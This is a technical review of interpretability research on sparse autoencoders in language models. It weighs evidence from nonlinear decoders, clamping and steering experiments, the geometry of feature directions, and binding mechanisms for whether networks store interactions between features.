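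Dooms and colleagues trained all three versions on every second layer of Qwen 3.5, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. The quadratic version had the lowest error at each of these layers, followed by the composite and then the atomic version. They conclude that composite units capture structure that atomic ones miss.

Some improvement was to be expected, because each version can do everything the previous one can. The improvement would also occur if activations were plain sums. In the table above, atomic units for the two axes can produce the 4 and the 9 but neither of the 6s, so they miss 72 of the table's total squared size of 169. A composite unit can produce the 6s by subtracting the square along one diagonal from the square along the other. The atomic units therefore fail on an activation that two ordinary SAE entries would reconstruct perfectly.

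Most of the bilinear versions also beat a TopK SAE with 32 active entries. Dooms and colleagues converted the SAE's error in x into an error in xxᵀ. For an activation of length 1 and a reconstruction of the same length, a squared error of 0.10 becomes 0.195. The conversion is exact, but the comparison still favours the bilinear autoencoder, because it trains on xxᵀ while the SAE trains on x. The bilinear autoencoder can also use all 8,192 of its units at once. The result shows that quadratic units describe xxᵀ efficiently, but it is not evidence that the network stores interactions between features. Dooms and colleagues present their three hypotheses as working assumptions, not as claims about networks.

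### Curved features as a rival explanation

In an earlier Qwen model, Dooms and Gauderis found that the first digits of years formed an off-centre circle and that shades of meaning of "new" formed a triangle. They inspected about 50 candidate features, chosen because their units interacted strongly. Most concepts were largely linear, but roughly half also had some nonlinear structure.

Dooms and colleagues found similar patterns in Qwen 3.5. One unit separated uses of "in" before a time from uses before a place. Another placed examples of "de" in names between the English "of" and unrelated uses of "de". The researchers picked these examples by hand, but they also show six units that they didn't select for interest. Two of those were mainly linear, and the other four were more clustered.

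Such features could instead explain any gain from product terms. Suppose a network represents temperature along a curve, with a temperature of t at the point (t, t²). An autoencoder might represent this curve with two entries, "warm" and "hot", which both point along the first axis. At t = 3, let their strengths be 1 and 2. The linear part of the decoder gives (3, 0), but the correct point is (3, 9). Squaring the total strength recovers the 9, since (1 + 2)² = 1² + 2² + 2(1 × 2). The last term uses the product of "warm" and "hot", although both are fragments of a single concept.

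If products mostly describe curves, the strongest interactions should be between entries with similar meanings and directions. If they describe combined meanings, the strongest interactions should include many pairs of unrelated entries. Star with coffee and surgery with transgender topics fit the second prediction, while "customers" with "consumers", from one of PolySAE's three-way interactions, fits the first. These few chosen examples can't show which is more typical, but PolySAE's weights contain the interaction strengths of all 134 million pairs, so it would be easy to compare them with the angles between the entries.

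### What a better fit says about the network

A nonlinear decoder may fit activations better because the network stores products of features, because the features are curved, or because the decoder corrects the encoder's mistakes. Which explanation the results appear to support depends partly on which functions the designers allowed the decoder to express.

Dooms and colleagues found that five dimensions were enough to describe most of their composite units fairly well, while quadratic units from the same layer of the same model typically used nearly all the dimensions available. The number of dimensions a feature seems to have therefore depends partly on how many squares a unit is allowed to combine.

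Dooms and colleagues compared bilinear autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties. Individual units agreed by only 15 to 50 percent, but the spaces spanned by the units together agreed by more than 90 percent when the penalties were similar. The overall space is therefore more likely than any single unit to be a property of the model's activations. Dooms and colleagues conclude that asking which units are "true" may be less useful than asking which set is easiest to interpret.

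The same caution applies to Claflin's two groups of entries and to PolySAE's split into linear and product terms, because both are divisions of the autoencoder's own parts. Dooms and colleagues suggest that the most promising next step for their own units is a test on the model itself, which would remove a unit's contribution from the activation and measure how the model's behaviour changes.

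## Evidence from interventions on interaction features

A decoder with product terms can fit activations better even if the network never uses those products. Researchers can test whether the network uses them by changing something inside it and measuring the effect on its output. Claflin changed a single integration feature, and Koromilas and colleagues steered GPT-2 Small with pairs of PolySAE directions. Both found effects on the output, but neither experiment tested whether the network stores a relationship between two features.

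### What an intervention adds

In the star and coffee example, a decoder gets credit for reconstructing the 6 in (2, 3, 6) whether or not any later layer uses it, but editing the 6 can show whether it affects later layers. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes a similar point about features in general. Researchers usually find features by observation and then use them for interventions, but two accounts of a network can fit every activation it normally produces and still predict different effects from the same edit.

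In the settings tested in that paper, the typical steering edit lay almost entirely outside the space spanned by the observed activations. The effects of such edits may therefore be weak evidence of how the network processes the activations it produces by itself.

### Interactions in a 2×2 design

Detecting an interaction between two factors requires testing all four combinations, as with surprise and the two nouns. This is called a 2×2 design. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) measures an interaction as the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects. The table gives invented scores for how strongly a model favours the word "devastated" after four kinds of text.

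| Text | Additive case | Non-additive case |
|---|---|---|
| Informal, neutral | 1 | 1 |
| Informal, emotional | 3 | 3 |
| Formal, neutral | 2 | 2 |
| Formal, emotional | 4 | 7 |
| Interaction | 4 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 0 | 7 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 3 |

In the additive case, emotion adds 2 to the score whether the text is formal or informal. In the non-additive case, it adds 2 if the text is informal and 5 if it is formal.

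The measured interaction depends on the scale. Language models give each possible next token a score, called a logit, and convert the logits into probabilities. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens with equal logits, and each of two edits raises the first token's logit by 2. The edits are additive in logits, but the token's probability rises from 50 to 88 percent with either edit alone and to 98 percent with both, an interaction of −28 points.

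Interactions are easy to find in a model's output. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) describes adding words to 25 sentences and measuring how positive a sentiment classifier rated them. "Not" and "bad" each had a negative effect separately, but "not bad" had a strong positive effect. Claflin has this kind of combination in mind, though changing the text can't show where in the network it happens.

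### The clamping experiment on feature 4022

Claflin wanted units he could edit, so he trained a second SAE on the 300 numbers inside the nonlinear part of his sequential model. He calls its 7,500 features "integration features". They describe the component that corrects the first SAE's reconstruction, so clamping one affects the language model only through that correction.

The experiment had four steps:

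1. Using texts written by Google's Gemini model, Claflin looked for the ordinary SAE features whose activity differed most, by a t-test, between texts with and without a property. He chose feature 21607 for emotion and feature 21781 for formality.
2. He ranked the integration features by how much their activity varied across formal or informal and emotional or neutral texts. Feature 4022 came first, with F = 26.72 and p = 2.85 × 10⁻⁹. (F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them.)
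3. He clamped feature 4022 at multiples from −4 to 4.
4. He measured how the logits changed for four lists of words, which Gemini 2.5 had generated beforehand.

Claflin gives three words for each list:

| | Low emotion | High emotion |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal** | perhaps, therefore, consequently | profoundly, devastated, extraordinary |
| **Casual** | yeah, basically, whatever | totally, literally, absolutely |

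He reports a significant interaction between formality and emotion, with F = 5.06 and p = 0.027. The casual, high-emotion words drove it by moving in the opposite direction to the others. He also gives results for three clamp values:

| Clamp | p-value | Size of interaction |
|---|---|---|
| −4× | 0.0273 | 0.0007 |
| 0× | 0.0257 | 0.0001 |
| 4× | 0.0397 | 0.0004 |

Claflin concludes that the formality and emotion features combine nonlinearly.

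### Why the result does not show that the features combine

The two factors in this test are categories of output words. Changing feature 4022 affected the four word lists in a non-additive pattern, but changing an ordinary direction can also do this. Claflin did not turn the emotion and formality features on and off in four combinations, so the test can't show that one feature's effect depends on the other.

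A purely grammatical feature could produce this result, because all three of the casual, high-emotion words end in "-ly", compared with one of the three words in each other list. Suppose feature 4022 raises the logit of every "-ly" word by 0.0006 and does nothing else. The average change is then 0.0006 for the casual, high-emotion list and 0.0002 for the others, so the interaction is 0.0006 − 0.0002 − 0.0002 + 0.0002 = 0.0004, the size Claflin reports at 4×. If the feature also lowered all the logits by the same small amount, the drop would cancel out of the interaction but could make the average change negative for the other lists. Nothing shows that this is what happened.

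It may seem odd that the interaction was significant with the feature clamped to zero. However, setting a feature to zero removes its normal activity, so this is a real edit. If 1× is the normal level, the three clamps change it by −5, −1 and +3 times that level. A direction with a simple proportional effect would then give interactions in the ratio 5 : 1 : 3, and the reported sizes, rounded to one digit, are in the ratio 7 : 1 : 4. The F-test ignores the overall scale of the changes, which would explain why the p-values are so similar. The three results are probably one finding measured three times. (If Claflin's baseline was instead the language model with its original activations, some of the difference at zero could come from the imperfect reconstruction.)

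The effects are also tiny. If the sizes are in logits, as they appear to be, a change of 0.0007 would raise a token's probability from 10 percent to about 10.006 percent. This is partly expected, because the nonlinear term makes only a small correction. The effects may be real, but they are far too small to produce a difference like that between joy at a surprise birthday and anxiety at a surprise diagnosis.

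Feature 4022 was picked from 7,500 features, but its p-value from the ranking in step 2 is still about 0.00002 after multiplying by 7,500, so it very probably responds differently to the four kinds of text. The test on the word lists is weaker, because its p-value of 0.027 would not be significant after a standard correction for even two tests.

The sample is also unclear. An F of 5.06 gives a p-value of 0.027 only with roughly a hundred observations. With one observation for each of the twelve words, the p-value would be about 0.055. Claflin may have used longer lists than he prints, or he may have measured the same words repeatedly. If he counted repeated measurements as independent, the result might not hold for other casual, emotional words. But he fixed the lists in advance, so he couldn't choose words to suit the outcome.

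Claflin could not work out what the integration features mean. The tokens that activated them most strongly were often "that" and closing brackets. He suggests that such features encode less obvious relationships, which this method misses. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which activation patterns failed to reveal features with a particular effect on the output, so these tokens do not rule out a causal role. But they fit a grammatical feature at least as well as a relationship between formality and emotion.

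### What the controls answer

As a control, Claflin clamped feature 1113, which was active but did not distinguish between the four kinds of text. He found no systematic effect on the word lists, with p-values above 0.18 at every clamp. So not every active integration feature produces the interaction when edited.

But one such feature is not enough to show how unusual feature 4022 is. If none of the 7,500 features had a real effect, about 375 would still reach p < 0.05 by chance. Clamping a few hundred randomly chosen features would give a proper comparison. Claflin did check some other features. He reports in the 2025 version that they showed no interaction, but in the 2026 version he reports only that not all of them showed one.

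He also edited the weights of the linear term and again found no interaction. A linear edit that raised only "-ly" words would have produced one, so the result is informative, though he considers it unsurprising for a linear component. This control shows that the word lists don't create an interaction for every edit, but not that feature 4022 represents a product.

A direct test would set the emotion and formality features to each of the four combinations of low and high and measure the interaction in the output. Claflin could then repeat the test with feature 4022 held at a fixed value. If the interaction shrank, feature 4022 would be contributing at least part of it.

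### PolySAE's steering experiments

Koromilas and colleagues took 27 combined concepts from their examples of interactions, such as "Canada" with "oil" for the Keystone pipeline. For each concept, they summed the directions of the two PolySAE entries, scaled the sum, and injected it into GPT-2 Small's eighth layer at every token. They wrote 12 neutral prompts per concept, which gave 324 cases, and compared the results to those from no steering and from steering with an ordinary SAE's directions. They measured the target word's rank in the model's list of likely next tokens.

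PolySAE steering improved the target's rank in 230 of the 324 cases (71 percent) and worsened it in 3. Averaged over the prompts, the target ranked higher with PolySAE than without steering for all 27 concepts, and higher than with the ordinary SAE for 21. The average gain over the ordinary SAE was 41.5 places, which would hardly matter if the target started in 1,000th place but would make it the most likely next word if it started in 42nd.

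The unsteered model, when asked to name a controversial cross-border pipeline project, named the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which is a trade agreement. It named Keystone XL with PolySAE steering and Trans Mountain with ordinary SAE steering. Keystone XL fits "cross-border" better, but Trans Mountain is also a controversial Canadian oil pipeline, so the ordinary directions combined "Canada" and "oil" quite well. Some other examples are weaker. Steering with "Dragon" and "steel" was meant to produce "Iron", but the model named a fictional enemy faction the "Grim Reaper".

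The vector Koromilas and colleagues injected is the sum of two ordinary directions, although they describe the experiment as steering with learned interaction directions. For star and coffee, the steering vector would be (1, 1, 0), which leaves out the product's direction, (0, 0, 1). The experiment therefore can't show whether the interaction adds anything to steering with both constituents.

Koromilas and colleagues also report no results for steering with either constituent alone, so two of the four conditions in a 2×2 design are missing. Steering with "Canada" alone might have been enough to produce "Keystone". With those two conditions, they could have calculated an interaction in the output. Injecting only the product direction, which PolySAE's decoder contains for every pair, would have tested the stored relationship itself.

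The experiment does compare the quality of two dictionaries, but differences in the strength of the edits may confound that comparison. Koromilas and colleagues don't report the strength or indicate that they matched the vectors' lengths. They report that the ordinary SAE often failed to change the text at all, which could mean that its directions were worse or that its edits were weaker.

Their angle measurements avoid this problem because cosine similarity ignores length. For each concept, they averaged GPT-2's activations over 20 sentences that contained it and over 20 that did not, and took the difference between the averages as the concept's true direction. PolySAE's summed directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.372 with the true direction, compared with 0.311 for the ordinary SAE. PolySAE was closer for 11 concepts and the ordinary SAE for 2, with 14 ties. This supports the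 earlier finding that PolySAE learns somewhat better entries, but a cosine of 0.372 means only about 14 percent of the steering vector's squared length lies along the concept's direction.

### Joint effects without a stored relationship

Even a complete 2×2 experiment on a network's output would not show where the interaction occurs, because later layers can create one. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) points out that attention can do this because it multiplies numbers together. Ma and colleagues found large joint effects when they steered models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam-style questions. A model of the effects that included pairwise interactions ranked combinations of SAE features with a fidelity of 0.78, compared with 0.59 for a model that only added individual effects.

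Strong interactions can also come from backup components rather than from combined meanings. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removed attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, while GPT-2 Small chose which of two names should complete a sentence. Removing the three main heads reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, because backup heads took over. Removing all eleven main and backup heads reduced it by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 expected from adding their separate effects.

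Redundancy can also make a joint effect smaller than the sum. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports the effects of removing features three at a time in a model of cell biology. Of 5,000 effects on other features, 94.1 percent were smaller than the sum of the separate effects and 0.14 percent were larger. Language models may differ, but a departure from additivity would not be enough to support Claflin's idea that a new meaning emerges from a combination.

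Apparent interactions can also depend on the size or type of edit. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) suppressed three SAE features in pairs, at a strength of 500 each, and every pair broke the model's explanation of how an engine works. Suppressing any one of the three at a strength of 1,000 did the same, so the paired results alone don't show a joint effect. In *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026), the difference between two interactions among groups of heads was 0.750 when researchers replaced the heads' outputs with averages and 0.413 when they used zeros, though the interactions' ranking stayed the same.

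### Removing an interaction from the activation

The 2×2 formula also works on activations, which brings it closer to the question of storage. Let star and coffee each be absent or present, with activations of (0, 0, 0) for neither, (1, 0, 0) for star, (0, 1, 0) for coffee and (1, 1, 1) for both. The interaction is

(1, 1, 1) − (1, 0, 0) − (0, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 0) = (0, 0, 1)

If the network only added the two features, the interaction between them would be zero. Researchers can subtract the interaction from the activation and test whether the network still works.

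*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) reports an intervention experiment on tasks with three inputs, A, B and C. The researchers split the activation at the last token into an average, a part for each input, a part for each pair and a part for all three. They then removed one interaction at a time and let the model continue. Removing the BC or CA part barely changed how often the correct answer was among the model's top three. Removing the AB part changed this accuracy drastically at layer 15, as did removing the three-way part at layer 18.

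This is better evidence for stored interactions than Claflin's clamping or PolySAE's steering. The activation contained something that the separate effects of the inputs could not explain, and the model relied on it. The contrast with the other two pairs also makes it unlikely that just any comparable edit would have done the same damage.

However, the subtraction doesn't distinguish a product term from an ordinary "Starbucks" feature, because either would give the same (0, 0, 1). Distinguishing them would require a test that varies the feature strengths. The experiment does establish that a network can store and use the result of combining its inputs, whereas the interventions by Claflin and by Koromilas and colleagues show only that certain directions affect the output.

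## Evidence from the angles between feature directions

Claflin hypothesizes that the overlap between feature directions records how concepts relate and is not noise. Studies from 2026 partly support him, since they find that directions for related concepts tend to overlap systematically. But they explain much of this overlap by which concepts occur in the same texts, and an ordinary sum of features can produce such overlap. The angle between two directions is also the same for every text, so it can't record how two concepts combine in a particular text.

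### Overlap that carries no information

The overlap between two directions of length 1 is their dot product, which is 0 if they are perpendicular, 1 if they are identical and −1 if they are opposite. Some overlap is unavoidable when features outnumber dimensions. By a bound that Shi and colleagues review, the average squared overlap among d directions in m dimensions is at least

(d − m) / (m(d − 1))

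This gives a typical overlap of at least 0.0171 for 50,000 directions in 3,200 dimensions, the size of Claflin's SAE. For random directions, the typical overlap would be 0.0177. Slight overlap among all the directions is therefore expected even if the features are unrelated, and only larger overlaps between particular pairs could be evidence of a relationship.

Claflin measured the total overlap among SAE entries and found it similar in his joint model and in an ordinary SAE. If overlap in an ordinary SAE stores relationships between features, one might expect less of it in the joint model, which gives those relationships a separate pathway. But this is a weak test, because unavoidable overlap probably makes up most of the total over 1.25 billion pairs.

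A neuron can be polysemantic even when feature directions don't overlap. Suppose two features have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) across two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, yet the directions are perpendicular. So a neuron could respond to both "late" and "party" even if the directions for these concepts had no overlap. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions instead of the neurons. Their definition requires that each feature's direction overlap with at least one other, and that a single decoder recover every feature's strength to a stated accuracy.

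### When overlap lowers the error

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied what happens when features tend to occur together, as words do. Their autoencoder has the same design as the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, in which the decoder reads each feature along the direction that the encoder used to write it. Before the ReLU, the reading for feature i is

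|wᵢ|²fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ

where wᵢ is the feature's direction, fᵢ is its strength and bᵢ is a constant. The first term is the feature's own signal, and the sum is interference from other features. Interference does harm if it raises the reading when feature i is absent. If it arrives mainly when feature i is present, it can make up for a weak signal, and Prieto and colleagues call it constructive.

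Suppose that "December" and "Christmas" each occur in 10 percent of texts and that the network has only one number in which to store them. It could arrange them in three ways:

- **December only.** The network stores "December" perfectly and gives "Christmas" no direction, so the decoder always guesses its average, 0.1.
- **Same direction.** Each word adds 0.71 to the stored number, and the decoder multiplies that number by 0.71 to read either word. Each word present therefore adds 0.5 to both readings. If both are present, both readings are 1, which is correct. If only one is present, both readings are 0.5, and the squared errors add up to 0.5.
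- **Opposite directions.** The words add 1 and −1, and a ReLU removes negative readings. This works unless both words are present, when they cancel and the squared errors add up to 2.

The table gives the average squared error, which depends on how often the words occur together.

| Arrangement | Never together | Together by chance (1% of texts) | Usually together (8% of texts) |
|---|---|---|---|
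| December only | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Same direction | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Opposite directions | 0 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Giving two words the same direction works better than dropping one of them whenever the words occur together more often than chance predicts. It works better than giving them opposite directions when more than a third of the texts with one word also contain the other.

Sharing also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths of the two directions add up to 1 if the words share a direction and to 2 if their directions are opposite. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights used in training many networks, therefore favours sharing.

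However, the network can no longer tell the words apart. In a text with "December" but not "Christmas", both readings are 0.5. The overlap reflects the tendency of the two words to appear together, so it gives the wrong readings when only one appears.

### The bag-of-words experiments

To test this on realistic data, Prieto and colleagues took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, leaving out common function words. For each block of 20 lines or paragraphs, they recorded only which of these words appeared. This "bag of words" approach gave them 1.6 million training samples in which the features were known and correlated as they are in real text. They trained an autoencoder to compress each sample, a list of 10,000 zeros and ones, into a much smaller layer and then rebuild it.

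When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network's reading for it was 0.2 instead of 1. Other words improved the reading in 81 percent of the test samples that contained "Christmas", and "December" and "day" were among the words that contributed. When all twelve months appeared, their contributions nearly cancelled. When related words appeared without "Christmas", the ReLU and a negative constant suppressed the false signal. "Beatles" depended even more on context. The network explained almost none of the word's variance from the word alone, but more than half from whole samples.

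The directions for the months formed a circle, reflecting how often the months occur together. January, for example, occurs more often with December and February than with August. Replacing the autoencoder with a small transformer, the type of network used for language models, also produced a circle of months and clusters of related words.

Prieto and colleagues say a feature is in **linear superposition** if a linear decoder (a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, plus a constant) recovers it accurately, and in **nonlinear superposition** if only a nonlinear decoder can. Two independent features in opposite directions are a simple example of nonlinear superposition. If each is active 10 percent of the time, a ReLU decoder explains 89 percent of each feature's variance. Shi and colleagues calculate that a linear decoder can explain at most 50 percent, however rare the features are.

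The months were in linear superposition, since a linear decoder explained 98 percent of their variance. For a model with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues required a decoder to explain at least half of a word's variance. By that standard, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and another 4,073 were in nonlinear superposition. Constructive interference therefore adds to the older account of superposition without replacing it.

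In both linear and nonlinear superposition, the activation is a plain sum of feature directions, and only the method of reading it differs. Nonlinear superposition is therefore different from the nonlinear integration that Claflin proposes.

The angles also changed with the number of dimensions, even when the relationships in the data stayed the same. In an experiment with 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a ring, the network arranged the feature directions in a circle when it had fewer than 6 dimensions, in opposite pairs when it had 6 to 10, and perpendicular to each other when it had 12. In the Wikipedia data, clusters of related words were clear with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but weight decay restored them.

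This suggests that the overlap saved space rather than storing relationships the network needed. This may be because an autoencoder only has to reconstruct its input. Information about how concepts relate is more useful for a language model's task.

The angles between feature directions can be meaningful even when the network stores the concepts poorly. The directions for words still clustered by topic when the network explained less than 30 percent of the variance in whether each word was present.

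### Angles from statistics and from tasks

The link between angles and co-occurrence is precise enough to predict the shape of some representations. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, began with word embeddings, simple models that give each word one vector. With enough dimensions, the dot product of two words' vectors is approximately

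log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is how often the words occur near each other and PᵢPⱼ is how often they would do so by chance. If two words occur together twice as often as chance predicts, their dot product is about 0.7.

Karkada and colleagues then assumed that how strongly two months are associated depends only on the time between them. This assumption alone implies that the months form a closed loop. The prediction matched the internal representations of a large language model and embeddings trained on Wikipedia. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.96 between predicted and actual month vectors, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the month labels. The actual vectors came directly from co-occurrence counts, so this test confirms the predicted shape but does not show that language models learn it.

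Direct co-occurrence is only part of the explanation. When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence containing two months, the months still formed a circle in embeddings of moderate size. They attribute this to the season, which affects many other words. For example, January and February might both appear near "snow" even if they never appear together. An angle can therefore reflect similar contexts as well as shared ones. This still isn't integration in Claflin's sense, because he distinguishes integration from both co-occurrence and similarity.

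Geometric structure can also arise without correlation in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to name the compass direction of one American city from another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated. The network still learned the cities' coordinates, and a linear probe explained 98 percent of the variance in the positions of cities left out of the probe's training. Keeping only the directions for the coordinates reduced the network's accuracy from 98 to 93 percent, while removing them reduced it to 22 percent.

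City coordinates are the most favourable case for Claflin, because the network uses the geometry to work out relationships. Subtracting Denver's coordinates from Seattle's shows that Seattle is about 8 degrees north and 17 degrees west of Denver. Storing two coordinates for each of a thousand cities takes far fewer numbers than storing the relationship between every pair. But each coordinate describes one city, so it is identity information in Claflin's terms. The network computes the relationship when it compares two cities.

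### Structural and incidental interference

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) makes a distinction close to Claflin's. **Incidental interference** occurs when a network saves space by using the same dimensions for unrelated features. It can do this for marine biology and abstract algebra, for example, because they rarely appear in the same text. **Structural interference** occurs when features share dimensions because they are related, as the days of the week might. Ivanov and colleagues want interpretability methods to remove incidental interference and preserve structural interference.

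Their example has five features in three dimensions:

- rock (0.5, 0.87, 0), paper (0.5, −0.87, 0) and scissors (−1, 0, 0)
- heads (0, 0, 1) and tails (0, 0, −1)

The first three of the five directions form a triangle in one plane, and the other two lie on a separate axis, the coin axis. An SAE that returned the five directions as a list would leave this grouping implicit. To recover it, Ivanov and colleagues multiply each direction by its own transpose to get a matrix, then add the five matrices. The sum, called the frame operator, is a diagonal matrix with entries 1.5, 1.5 and 2. It stretches every direction in the triangle's plane by 1.5 and the coin axis by 2, so the amount of stretching identifies each feature's group. The method doesn't depend on the order in which the features are listed.

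The frame operator finds features that share a subspace, but not why they share it. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, five unrelated features shared a plane, arranged as a pentagon. In their main experiments, 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features each, Ivanov and colleagues gave every feature the same importance and the same chance of being active. Their theory of how features divide into groups therefore doesn't require any features to be related. Distinguishing structural from incidental interference requires information about the data or about what the network does with the features.

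The triangle also doesn't encode which move beats which. Every pair of moves has the same dot product, −0.5, and a dot product is the same in either order, so it can't show that rock beats scissors rather than the reverse. Swapping the labels "rock" and "paper" reverses the rule but leaves all the angles unchanged. A later layer could rotate the triangle clockwise by a third of a circle, which takes each move to the one that beats it. That layer's weights would then store the rule, and the triangle would only make it easy to apply.

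### What a fixed angle cannot record

Claflin's own example shows the limit most clearly. Suppose the direction for "surprise" has an overlap of 0.3 with the direction for "joy", while "birthday" has an overlap of 0.5 and "diagnosis" −0.5. With every feature at strength 1, the readings for joy are:

| | Without surprise | With surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Neither noun | 0 | 0.3 |
| Birthday | 0.5 | 0.8 |
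| Diagnosis | −0.5 | −0.2 |

Surprise adds 0.3 every time, so a surprise diagnosis seems less upsetting than an expected one. For surprise to make the diagnosis more upsetting, the overlap would have to be negative in that text and positive in the birthday text, but the overlap is fixed. The interaction for "birthday" is 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.3 + 0 = 0, and it would be zero whatever the angles were.

A neuron in the next layer could still create an interaction from these readings, and the angles would affect whether it became active. But the activation before that neuron would be a plain sum.

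The angle between two feature directions depends on the weights that write the features, so it stays the same whatever text the network reads. Angles therefore belong with the weights among the four places where a network could keep a relationship. They can record that two concepts are related, tend to occur together or appear in similar contexts, but not what the concepts mean together in the present text.

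This limit applies only if each feature keeps the same direction in every text. Karkada and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues (2025), who gave language models prompts that followed a random walk on a grid. The prompt shaped the geometry of the models' representations. A sum of features could account for this if the network added features for each word's position on the grid. Those features would hold information specific to the text as components of the activation, not as angles between fixed directions.

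### How far the geometry supports Claflin

The evidence supports a weaker version of the claim, that overlap is often meaningful and treating all of it as noise discards information. It does not support a second kind of encoding. Prieto and colleagues conclude that the rich geometry they found can arise without nonlinearly encoded information. They suggest that features such as coordinates and cosines may be an exception to strict linearity, because doubling a cosine gives a different value rather than a stronger version of the same one, but this exception concerns single features, not combinations.

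Their strongest evidence comes from small networks with known features. In a trained language model, researchers have to estimate the directions first, and an SAE can introduce overlap that isn't in the network. In the earlier example of absorption, the SAE's entries for "animal" and "dog" had an overlap of 0.71, although the network's own directions were perpendicular. A researcher could mistake this overlap for a stored relationship.

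A fairer test of Claflin's idea would compare pairs of concepts that occur together equally often and in equally similar contexts, but differ in whether they produce a new meaning. For example, "star" and "coffee" could be matched with an equally rare pair that has no joint meaning. If the directions overlapped more for the pairs with new meanings, co-occurrence and similarity could not explain the difference. The angles would then be evidence that a network's geometry reflects integration, though later layers would still have to combine the features.

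## Evidence from studies of binding

The angle between two feature directions is fixed, so it can't record which colour goes with which shape in a particular picture. A network that describes the picture correctly must represent that pairing in some other way. Psychologists and neuroscientists call the task of linking the right features the binding problem. Research on it provides the clearest evidence that networks store relationships in their activations. The language models in these studies, however, seem to do so mainly by adding vectors, without needing to multiply features.

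### Why a plain sum fails

*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) illustrates the binding problem with two pictures, one of a red square and a blue circle and the other of a blue square and a red circle. The features of both pictures have the same sum, so a later layer that receives only that sum cannot tell the pictures apart.

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) defines binding as the information a representation contains about which of the possible objects are present. If these two pictures are the only possibilities and are equally likely, the plain sum lacks one bit of this information.

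Multiplying the feature strengths doesn't supply the missing bit. Red, blue, square and circle each have strength 1 in both pictures, so red × square, red × circle and every other product are also 1 in both. The interaction terms in Claflin's decoder and in PolySAE would therefore add the same vector for both pictures. To represent the binding, a network has to combine or label the features of each object before it adds the objects together.

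Feng and Steinhardt (2023) point out in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that a language model can't rely on its weights to store relationships specific to the text it is reading. It can learn during training that Paris is the capital of France, but "Alice lives in France" may be true only in the current text, so this information has to be in the activations.

### Three ways to bind features

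In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed **tensor products**. His method, which comes from cognitive science, treats a structure as a set of fillers, each paired with a role, and represents it as

T = Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

where fᵢ is the vector for a filler and rᵢ the vector for its role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a table. Let the colours be the fillers, with red as (1, 0) and blue as (0, 1), and the shapes the roles, with square as (1, 0) and circle as (0, 1). The picture of a red square and a blue circle becomes

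| | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 1 | 0 |
| **Blue** | 0 | 1 |

The other picture has its 1s in the opposite corners. To find the colour of the square, a network can multiply the table by the vector for "square". This picks out the left column, (1, 0), which is the vector for red. The result is exact if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. The table can also be a filler in a larger structure, as *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020) notes, so the method can represent a phrase within a sentence.

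The drawback is that two vectors of 3,200 numbers each give a table of about 10 million, which a network would have to compress into an ordinary activation. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b, where the matrix W compresses the table and b is a constant.

**Role matrices** avoid the large table. Wattenberg and Viégas write the ordered pair (x, y) as

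r = Ax + By

where A and B are fixed matrices, one for each role. The duck and the capybara were a simple case. If A and B are random rotations and the feature directions are nearly perpendicular, the rotated directions will be nearly perpendicular too. A later layer can then read a feature v in the first role by measuring how far r extends along Av. Wattenberg and Viégas find this method plausible for transformers, because an attention layer already multiplies information from other tokens by a matrix and adds the result to the current token.

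The two methods are closely related because, for any fixed role, compressing the tensor product is equivalent to multiplying the filler by a matrix. If the roles are a short fixed list, such as subject, verb and object, the activation is therefore still a sum of separate contributions from each word. A tensor product multiplies features together only if the role is a feature of the input, like "square". Even then, it multiplies them within each object, which is why it works where products of the totals fail.

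**Identifier vectors** suit a network that keeps a separate activation for each token. The network adds a matching tag to tokens that belong together. With p and q as the tags, the first picture's description would have the activations

red + p, square + p, blue + q, circle + q

and the second would have

blue + p, square + p, red + q, circle + q.

The network finds the square's colour by matching the square's tag to a colour's tag. The four activations add up to the same total in both cases, so this method works only because the tokens' activations stay separate. The relationship exists only as a match between two activations, so no single activation contains it.

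The mechanisms would have very different effects on an SAE's dictionary. The table shows how many entries it would need to cover 50,000 features.

| Mechanism | Entries for m features | If m = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Role matrices, two roles | 2m | 100,000 |
| Tensor product | up to m² | up to 2.5 billion |
| Identifiers, the same in every text | m, plus a few for the tags | slightly over 50,000 |

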